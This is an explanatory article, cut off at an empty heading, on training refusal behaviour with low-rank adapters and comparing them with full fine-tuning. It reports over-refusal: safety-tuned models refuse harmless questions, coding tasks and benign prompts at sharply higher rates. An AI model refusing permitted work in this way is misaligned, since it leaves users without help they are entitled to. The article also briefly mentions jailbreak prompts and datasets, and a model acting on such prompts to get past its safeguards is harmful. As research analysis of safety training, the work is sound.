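# Low-rank adapters for training safety behaviour: how they encode it, how far it can be controlled, and how well it transfers

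## What a low-rank adapter is and how safety behaviour is trained and measured

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model, which means training it further on new examples after its main training. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers whose effect is added to that of the weights. Training an adapter takes less memory than full fine-tuning, the result fits in a small file, and many adapters can share a single copy of the model. Developers use LoRA to teach models tasks, formats and styles, and to train them to refuse harmful requests.

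That last use is harder to check than the others. It is easy to see whether a model writes working database queries, but a refusal has to hold up on requests that nobody anticipated when writing the training set.

### The equation

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A vector x (a list of numbers that represents a piece of text at some point inside the model) goes in, a weight matrix W multiplies it, and a new vector Wx comes out. For each matrix that a developer chooses to adapt, LoRA puts in place of W

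$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

as Hu, Shen and colleagues set out in *LoRA* (2021). W has d rows and k columns, so it turns k numbers into d numbers. A is an r by k matrix and B is d by r, which gives the product BA the same shape as W. The rank r is a small whole number that the developer picks, and α is a constant that scales the update. W stays frozen during training; only A and B change.

The adapted matrix outputs Wx + (α/r)B(Ax), and people speak of A as reading and B as writing because A is applied to the input first. Multiplying a row of A entry by entry with x and summing gives one number, which is large when x lines up with that row and zero when the two are at right angles. A has r rows, so Ax is r numbers. B multiplies each of its columns by one of these numbers and adds the results to the output. The rows of A therefore determine which inputs the adapter responds to, and the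 columns of B determine what it adds. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret*, writes the adapter's update as a sum of r pieces, each pairing one read direction with one write direction.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter does not change the model's behaviour at first. Dividing by r is convenient because, as Thinking Machines found, it makes the best learning rate (the size of each training step) nearly independent of the rank.

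### Two worked examples

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of around eight billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning would train all of them. At rank 16, A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries and B has the same number, so LoRA trains 131,072 entries, or 0.78% of the original count. In general, the number of trained entries is the rank times the sum of the input and output widths, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives.

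At rank 1 the same matrix needs only 8,192 trained numbers, but a model contains hundreds of such matrices. Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trained numbers in a rank-1 adapter covering every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Rank 1 therefore limits changes to any one matrix much more tightly than changes to the model as a whole.

The second example is small enough to do by hand. Let the input have three numbers, x = (2, 1, 4), let the rank be 1 and let α be 1. Suppose training has produced the single row A = (1, −1, 0.5) and the single column B = (0.2, 0, −1). Then

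Ax = (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 4) = 3

and the adapter adds 3 × B = (0.6, 0, −3) to whatever W outputs. Feed in (1, 3, 4) instead and Ax comes to 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing at all. Feed in (0, 1, −4) and Ax is −3, which adds the same vector with its signs reversed. A rank-1 adapter can push the output of its matrix only back and forth along one line. What varies with the input is how far, and which way.

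Since A and B are only multiplied together, the developer can compute BA once after training and add it to W entry by entry. In the example, both BA and W are tables of nine numbers. The merged model has the same structure as the original and runs at the same speed. Older kinds of adapter can't be merged because they have a non-linear step between their two matrices. Hu and colleagues found that, at a batch size of one, such adapters slowed a pass through the mid-sized GPT-2 model by 21 to 30%. Anyone who has kept A and B can undo the merge by subtracting BA to recover W. Many operators keep the adapters separate so that a server can use different adapters for different users with one copy of the model.

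### Where the idea came from

LoRA grew out of work on why a few thousand examples can usefully adjust a model with hundreds of millions of weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) studied this by freezing the model, fixing a random rule that spreads d numbers across all the weights, and training only those d numbers. The paper defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model with 355 million weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on a test of whether two sentences paraphrase each other and 774 on a larger set of question pairs. Both are rough upper estimates, since a random rule is unlikely to be the best one. Larger models and models with more pre-training tended to need fewer numbers.

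This led Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the change to each weight matrix might itself have low rank. Low intrinsic dimension does not imply low rank, because intrinsic dimension counts trained numbers over a whole model, while rank counts directions in one matrix. Their experiments supported the hypothesis. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, rank-1 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a gap within the noise. Hu and colleagues warned that a low rank may not be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language absent from pre-training.

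Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* calls the low rank "not terribly important". It treats LoRA as an efficient way to train a random slice of the possible weight changes, which works because small datasets carry little information. In the preprint *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that rank 1 can suffice for refusal and inferred that refusal is a low-rank task. If the *Primer* is right, this result is weaker evidence about refusal, because many small training sets would fit into a rank-1 adapter.

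### Tools for looking inside

To answer such a question, researchers have to examine what the adapter does to the model's internal vectors, and they have a few standard tools for this.

The **residual stream** is the vector that a transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this vector by a linear projection and adding its result back. After any layer, the stream is the starting vector plus everything added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) bases its analysis on this sum. An adapter's B writes directly to the stream when the adapter is on a matrix that ends an attention or MLP block (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). When the adapter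 is on a matrix that begins a block, A reads from the stream after a rescaling, and B writes into the block's interior.

The vectors inside a running model are its activations, and a **direction in activation space** is a fixed pattern of numbers along which they can vary. Researchers look for directions because single entries of the residual stream need not mean anything, since rotating the whole space and the model's matrices together would leave its behaviour unchanged. To find a refusal direction in the Llama 2 models, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) recorded the residual stream at the last token of paired examples, one refusing and one complying, and subtracted the complying vector from the refusing one.

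**Activation steering** adds a multiple of such a direction to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs to get a less noisy vector, then added it at every token after the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and LoRA with one equation. Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, whereas an adapter adds BA times the input. In the hand-worked example, the adapter left (1, 3, 4) unchanged, but steering with (0.6, 0, −3) would have shifted it like any other input.

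**Singular value decomposition (SVD)** rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts ordered by size, each with one read direction and one write direction. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. SVD is useful for analysing adapters because the rows of A are not unique when the rank exceeds 1. Mixing the rows and undoing the mixing in the columns of B leaves the product unchanged. Hu and colleagues used SVD to compare the A matrices of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter trained for the same task. Only the leading direction overlapped substantially, so they suspected that much of the larger adapter was noise.

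A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a smaller model trained to reconstruct another model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is used to separate features that are superimposed in the activations (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it, but the name is a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a feature may predict a behaviour, or even help to steer it, without being part of the computation that produces it in the unmodified model.

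### How refusal training works

The simplest method is supervised training. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make each token of that refusal more probable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights this way, using rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices and ten passes through the data. A training set made up only of harmful requests contains no example in which refusing is the wrong answer, so developers can mix in harmless requests with ordinary replies.

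Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. For a harmful request the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies; for a harmless request that merely sounds alarming, the order is the other way round. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

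Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. LoRA suits this method well because switching off the adapter gives back the starting model, so computing π₀ doesn't require a second copy of the weights.

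### Three measures, and why one will not do

The **harmful-answer rate** is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Papers that disguise the requests to get past a refusal usually call it the attack success rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the 310 policy-violating requests in the StrongREJECT test set and had another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge the answers, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the model. They define their "safety score" as the share of answers judged harmful, but safer models score higher in their plots, so the plotted score must be the share judged safe.

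**Over-refusal** is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The informative test cases are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process.

**Retained capability** is performance on ordinary tasks after safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured it in mathematics, science and programming using Pass@1. They sampled eight answers to each question, calculated the fraction that were correct, and averaged that fraction over the questions.

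A model that refuses every request has a harmful-answer rate of 0%, but it is useless because it also refuses harmless requests and solves no mathematics problems. A model that outputs gibberish does just as well on harmful answers and may also pass an over-refusal test, since gibberish is not a refusal. Only the capability test detects this failure. A third model refuses any request that contains an alarming word. It may do well on harmful requests and lose nothing in mathematics, where such words rarely occur, but it still refuses to help the programmer with the stuck process. This last failure is the easiest to miss, because a plot of safety against reasoning, the kind on which Xue and Mirzasoleiman base their argument, would show that model as both safe and capable.

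### Granularity, control and reach

The equation makes three questions about safety adapters precise. The first is how selectively an adapter can change behaviour. It adds something to the layer's output for every input where Ax is not zero, so refusing one kind of request without affecting the rest depends on how well A separates that kind from the rest. The second is who controls the adapter's effect. Someone who runs the model with the adapter as a separate file can change α or remove the update, but a user who reaches the merged model through a chat window can do neither. The third is how well refusal transfers to new requests, since A was trained on one set of requests, perhaps in one language, and users will send others.

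## How well low-rank adapters learn refusal compared with full fine-tuning

Refusal training often weakens some of a model's other abilities. In reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, researchers call this loss the safety tax, a name Huang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Safety Tax* (2025). They studied models trained first in reasoning, which made them less safe, and then in safety, which restored their safety but weakened their reasoning.

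*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the size of any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. A model whose mathematics score falls from 71 to 60 has a tax of 11 points. The formula does not include how safe the model became, so a tax figure means little without a safety figure.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for any loss of general ability and states that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" some of it. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning can test whether the loss is inevitable. If an adapter trained on the same refusals makes the model just as safe without harming its reasoning, the loss comes from the training method rather than from safety itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several alternatives to LoRA, including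 datasets of worked-out safety reasoning and a method that freezes the weights most critical for reasoning.

### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the two methods on three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Two are built on Qwen (7 and 14 billion weights) and one on Llama (8 billion). The training set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with very short answers, each containing the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. They trained for five passes through the data with full fine-tuning and ten with LoRA, and tested the model after every pass.

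Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on StrongREJECT and reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to where it started. The 14B model lost a little in programming and the 8B model a little on AIME, while the 7B model's scores rose slightly. Results on a second set of harmful requests, BeaverTails, followed the same pattern. Neither set uses jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal), which they left out of scope.

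They then cut the adapter down to find the smallest one that still worked, using the 14B model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Matrices.** Adapting the MLP alone did as well as adapting the MLP and attention together. The MLP in these models has three matrices. The up and gate projections widen the vector, and the down projection returns it to the residual stream's width. An adapter on the up-projection alone matched one on the whole MLP and beat it in programming. The down-projection alone did noticeably worse.
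- **Layers.** The model has 48 layers. Adapting only layers 17 to 32 did about as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse in programming. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 both gave worse results.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and rank 1's lead over higher ranks is weak evidence that a lower rank is better. It is safer to conclude that rank 1 is enough.

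To investigate why full fine-tuning does more damage, Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the 14B model's original weights from its fully tuned weights and computed the stable rank of the difference. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 if the change lies in a single direction and 50 if it is spread equally over fifty. For most layers it was between about 40 and 100. A rank-1 adapter has a stable rank of exactly 1 and produces similar safety, so they conjecture that most of the directions in the full update are unnecessary and that some of them interfere with reasoning. The measurement is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, since a matrix can change in many directions that have no effect on behaviour. A more direct check would be to keep only the largest few directions of the full update and test the model again.

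### A theory of excess rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support the conjecture with a theory about a much simpler system, linear regression, in which one matrix W must map inputs to correct outputs. A base task represents reasoning, and a fine-tuning task represents safety. Each task has its own correct matrix, Θ_base or Θ_ft, and its own set of input directions that carry its signal. All other directions carry only faint noise. They assume that the two sets of signal directions are at right angles to each other.

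Training starts from W = Θ_base, which solves the base task perfectly, and minimises the error on the safety data:

$$L(W) = s^2\,\lVert P(W-\Theta_{\text{ft}})\rVert^2 + n^2\,\lVert P^{\perp}W\rVert^2$$

s is the strength of the signal and n is the strength of the noise. P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the safety signal, P^⊥ keeps the rest, and the squared bars mean the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

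The second term causes the forgetting. Safety inputs contain a little noise along the reasoning directions. The reasoning weights turn that noise into error, so training can lower the error by deleting those weights. Full fine-tuning deletes all of them if it runs until the error can fall no further. The model's error on the base task is then at least C, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

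An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. As long as the safety signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best use of those directions is to learn the safety task first, which takes some number of them, r_ft. Any directions left over go to deleting the largest parts of the reasoning matrix. This gives

$$L_{\text{base}} \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{D_{\text{base}}} + \text{(a vanishing term)}$$

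where D_base is the stable rank of Θ_base. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also call it the intrinsic dimension, but it is a different quantity from the intrinsic dimension of Aghajanyan and colleagues, which counts trained numbers.

Suppose safety needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, so seven directions are spare. The base error is then at most about 7% of C if reasoning is spread evenly over 100 directions, but it can reach 70% if reasoning is spread over only 10. Too low a rank also causes problems, because the error on the safety task cannot fall below C(1 − r/D_ft), where r is the adapter's rank and D_ft is the stable rank of the safety matrix. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. In simulations, no rank did well on both tasks when D_base was 1.2, a narrow range of ranks did at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5.

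The theory explains the direction of the result better than its size. It predicts complete forgetting under full fine-tuning because it assumes training runs to convergence, whereas real runs stop after a few passes and the models keep much of their ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also don't measure D_base, the key quantity in the theory, for a language model's reasoning. They argue that reasoning is probably high-dimensional because it is complex, which is plausible but still a guess.

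### Ordinary chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, made the same comparison on ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning. They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from the SafeEdit collection, covering nine kinds of unsafe content and fifteen kinds of attack, with safe answers written by GPT-4. They tried both supervised refusal training and DPO, and used rank-8 adapters in most experiments.

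The table gives their results for training on safety data alone. WildJailbreak is a test set of disguised harmful requests. Its rows show the attack success rate, so lower is better. MATH-500 tests mathematics and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions; higher is better for both. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Before | Full, refusals | LoRA, refusals | Full, DPO | LoRA, DPO |
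|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 15.95 | 29.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.43 | 67.22 | 69.47 | 69.98 | 70.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 6.45 | 11.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 54.48 | 9.34 | 53.49 | 11.83 | 54.40 |
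| Mistral-7B, WildJailbreak | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 0.05 | 40.00 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 56.81 | 6.25 | 53.36 | 0.16 | 55.12 |

Refusal training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by one point with LoRA and by nearly eleven with full fine-tuning. But the model learned to refuse less reliably with LoRA, still giving harmful answers to about one in thirteen disguised requests, compared with one in two thousand after full fine-tuning. This safety gap was much smaller on Llama, where LoRA was an improvement with almost no drawback. On a 14B Qwen model, LoRA with the rank raised to 16 reduced attack success from 29.55% to 6.10% but still lowered the mathematics score by 3.8 points.

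LoRA seems to preserve more of a model's abilities than even a weaker dose of full fine-tuning would, so learning less probably doesn't fully explain its advantage. Mou and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with the usual remedy for forgetting, mixing 12,000 general-purpose examples in with the refusals. The resulting Qwen model had an attack success rate of 16.25% and scored 61.4 in mathematics, both worse than with LoRA. The Llama results, 15.30% and 42.0, were also both worse than with LoRA. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's plots, too, no checkpoint from full fine-tuning matched the best LoRA checkpoints. Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the adapter reading from directions nearly at right angles to the ones the original matrices use most.

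LoRA learned refusal least well with DPO, which left attack success at 29.40% for Qwen and 40.00% for Mistral, though it hardly changed their other abilities. Full DPO improved safety much more but severely damaged Mistral's other abilities. The adapters may have had too little training. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changes the weights far less than supervised refusal training does, and they ran full DPO for one pass through the data, compared with three for full refusal training. An adapter also learns slowly at first because its B matrix begins at zero. Thinking Machines found that very short LoRA runs work best at around fifteen times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and Mou and colleagues used ten times. If their LoRA runs with DPO were as short as the full ones, a higher rate or a second pass might close much of the safety gap.

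### Lost ability or refused questions

Some of the drops in the table are too large for lost knowledge to explain. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score about 25%, but fully tuned Llama scored 9.34%. Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models and found that they often refused harmless instructions. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it began with the right letter, so a refusal counted as wrong.

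Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same behaviour in programming, where their fully tuned model often refused to write code. An earlier evaluation by Jiang and colleagues had started each answer for the model with a sentence introducing a Python solution, which in effect bypassed the refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this is why the fully tuned model scored so well in that evaluation, and they removed the sentence from their own tests.

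So part of what researchers have called a loss of reasoning is over-refusal. A model that refuses too much still has the ability and may only need some harmless examples to show it again. The mixed training set, which adds general examples, allows a rough test. It raised Llama's MMLU score from 9.34% to 63.41%, above its starting point, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the required form. Qwen's mathematics score barely moved, from 60.4 to 61.4, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

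Reasoning tests can also completely miss a large increase in over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 1.6%. The version trained with SafePATH refused 41.2%, and the version trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4%. These figures don't show how often a rank-1 adapter would refuse such prompts.

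### When adapters match full fine-tuning

The experiments so far measure what safety training destroys. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines instead studied when an adapter learns a new task as well as full fine-tuning does. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. It measured log loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct text.

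High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. Its *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule based on this result, that an adapter should have at least as many trained parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from.

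By that rule, a rank-1 adapter has plenty of capacity to learn refusal. By the company's count, a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.9 million trained parameters. With about 4,000 training examples, that is enough for more than 450 tokens per answer, and refusals are usually shorter. The same is true of any other training set of that size with answers that short.

Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLP alone, even with about the same number of trainable parameters (rank 256 on attention, rank 128 on the MLP). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further, which agrees with what Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw for refusal. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

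Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The *Primer* warns that people often keep the old rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training rewards the good ones, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this because they estimated that reinforcement learning gives the model little information to learn. Every token of a supervised example provides some information, whereas a whole attempt at a problem provides only about one bit, which records whether the answer was right. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter has roughly ten times that many trained parameters.

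Hugging Face later reproduced Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning result on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, a rank-1 adapter followed the reward curve of full fine-tuning when trained at ten times its learning rate. The curve measured reward during training, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on new problems. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with proposed improvements to it and found that all the methods reached about the same peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate.

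*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is the closest of these tests to safety, because it trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, averaged over 15 runs each. The best learning rate for both methods was a quarter of the preset one. Using the preset rate instead of the best one lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4 points, so LoRA's drop was larger than the 2.06-point gap between the methods.

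*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Thinking Machines' results. It trained Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step procedures, such as handling an insurance claim, from a few thousand example conversations. On insurance claims, a judge model scored full fine-tuning 4.47 for task success and a rank-128 adapter 2.10. Capacity can't be the reason, because a rank-128 adapter on a model of this size can have hundreds of millions of trained parameters, and the insurance set had only 2,700 conversations. If the result holds up, some behaviours are hard for an adapter to learn even from a small dataset. A plain refusal is probably too simple to be one of them, but a safety policy that requires the model to check several conditions and then choose between refusing, warning and helping is more like handling an insurance claim.

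### Learning rates and the safety tax

The rule about learning rates also exposes a weakness in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison, which used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the best rates differ by a factor of ten, one of the two methods was trained at the wrong rate. Since LoRA learned to refuse well, the rate was probably too high for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues report that too high a rate in full fine-tuning tends to cause catastrophic forgetting. They used 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate for full fine-tuning was fifty times as high, so their plots may overstate the damage that full fine-tuning has to do. LoRA still has an advantage in Mou and colleagues' fairer comparison, so the advantage is probably not just a result of poorly chosen learning rates.

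Lower rank appears to limit how far training changes the model. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, with models of 1 to 3 billion weights. It tracked the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The divergence grew steadily with rank, and at rank 64 and above it was about ten times what it was at rank 16 and below. On one model, full fine-tuning produced at least ten times the divergence of a rank-16 adapter. Developers usually add a penalty to keep this drift small. Without the penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning collapsed to zero, while the adapter's stayed just below 4 with or without it.

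This supports the idea that low rank limits the effect of training. It gives less support to the idea that higher rank destroys abilities, since accuracy on the reasoning tests stayed about the same from rank 4 to rank 128. Rottman and colleagues ran each setting once, for 300 steps. They apparently used the same learning rate for the adapter and for full fine-tuning, so part of the gap between the two may have the same cause as in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiment.

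### The disagreement over instruction-tuned models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts that LoRA will do badly when the ability to be preserved is simple. To test this they gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on the reasoning that following instructions is less complex than solving hard problems. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness, and they count this as support for the theory. Yet Mou and colleagues found LoRA effective on four ordinary chat models. (The developers of SAILS, a method for building adapters from interpretable features, also claim that plain LoRA underperforms.)

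The two experiments have very little in common:

| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion weights | 7 to 14 billion |
| Training data | harmful requests with refusals | about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with GPT-4 answers |
| Rank | 1, their default | 8, or 16 for the largest model |
| Learning rate for LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Safety tests | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, SG-Bench, SALAD-Bench |
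| Ability tests | COPA, MultiRC, CB | MT-Bench, MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval |

The choice of ability tests probably does not explain the different results. COPA, MultiRC and CB are short exercises in everyday inference and reading comprehension, whereas Mou and colleagues tested mostly mathematics, knowledge and code. This difference could explain the results if LoRA preserved complex abilities in any model and simple ones in none, as the theory predicts. But LoRA refusal training barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended conversations and is about as close to plain instruction-following as a benchmark gets. The model scored 7.65 out of 10 before training and 7.64 after, compared with 6.64 after full fine-tuning.

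The theory attributes damage to directions left over once the adapter has learned the safety task. A rank-1 adapter has none left over, because any task takes up at least one. So if Xue and Mirzasoleiman used their default rank of 1 here, the theory doesn't explain why the chat model was damaged more than the reasoning models.

Mou and colleagues' own test of rank also goes against the theory, which predicts that general ability suffers as rank goes up. They found that rank mattered only slightly, but that very small ranks tended to reduce general ability more and very large ones tended to weaken the gain in safety.

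Model size and intensity of training seem likelier causes. The smallest model in Mou and colleagues' experiments is more than four times the size of Qwen2-1.5B, and a small model may have less capacity to learn a new behaviour without disturbing old ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained at five times Mou and colleagues' learning rate, and their standard schedule runs for ten passes through the data. That may be harmless in a 14B reasoning model but too much for a 1.5B chat model. The tests are also noisy, since CB has fewer than 60 questions in its public validation set. Running Mou and colleagues' recipe on the 1.5B model, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman's on a 7B chat model, would show whether the size or the recipe is responsible. For now, the single failure on a small model is weak evidence that LoRA is unsuited to chat models, and Mou and colleagues' results on four larger ones are better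 evidence that it works.

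## What the trained weights of an adapter show

The comparisons so far measured what a model does with an adapter attached. A developer who has the adapter file can also examine A and B directly, before anyone runs the model. At any rank above 1, the individual columns of B are partly arbitrary, so the developer can't work out what each one is for by going through them one at a time.

### One update, many pairs of matrices

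For any r by r matrix M that has an inverse,

$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

so BM and M⁻¹A give exactly the same adapter as B and A. A rank-2 adapter on a 2 by 2 matrix shows how much this matters. Leaving out the constant α/r, let

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives

$$BM=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1}A=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

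Both pairs multiply to the same matrix, so both add (3, 3) for the input (1, 3). If a researcher deletes the second write column and the second read row to find out what that component does, the first pair adds (3, 0) and the second adds (0, 0). The researcher would conclude from the first pair that the component supplies half of the output, and from the second that it supplies all of it.

The discrepancy has no upper limit. If the 1 in the top right corner of M is replaced with a number t, the deleted piece has size √(1 + t²) (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but the adapter as a whole stays the same for any t. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, deleting one component can change the update by any amount from the update's smallest singular value upwards. At rank 1, M is a single number, so only the scale and sign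 of the two vectors are arbitrary.

Some properties are the same for every choice of M. One is the span of B's columns, meaning all the outputs that the adapter can produce. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves this for the matrix B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, which projects any vector onto that span, and for its counterpart for A. Researchers who compare two adapters therefore need a measure that depends only on the spans. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses

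$$\frac{\lVert U_Y^{\top}U_X\rVert^2}{\min(r_1,r_2)}$$

where the columns of U_X and U_Y are at right angles, have length 1 and span the two spaces, and r₁ and r₂ are the ranks. The result is 0 if the spaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

SVD also identifies individual directions. *W2T* (2026) uses the SVD of BA as the standard form of an adapter because it depends only on the product. In the example, SVD gives one component of size 3 that reads and writes along (1, 0), and one of size 1 that reads and writes along (0, 1). Signs are not unique, because flipping a component's read and write directions together leaves BA unchanged. If two components have the same size, their directions aren't unique either, because rotating both read directions and both write directions by the same angle also leaves BA unchanged.

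A bigger problem is that SVD always returns directions at right angles, while those of learned behaviours need not be. Suppose the second pair in the example is the meaningful one, with a refusal that reads (3, −1) and writes (1, 0), and a formatting habit that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). SVD would still return the first pair, getting only the refusal's write direction and the formatting habit's read direction right. SVD also ranks components by how much they stretch a vector, so a component can rank highly even if real text rarely activates it.

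Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that single components are meaningful. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) points out that ranking them makes sense only if training breaks the symmetry between equivalent pairs. In its tests on two language-classification tasks, a training method designed to break this symmetry produced an order that captured the update's largest parts much sooner than a random order and came close to the order from SVD.

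### Intruder dimensions

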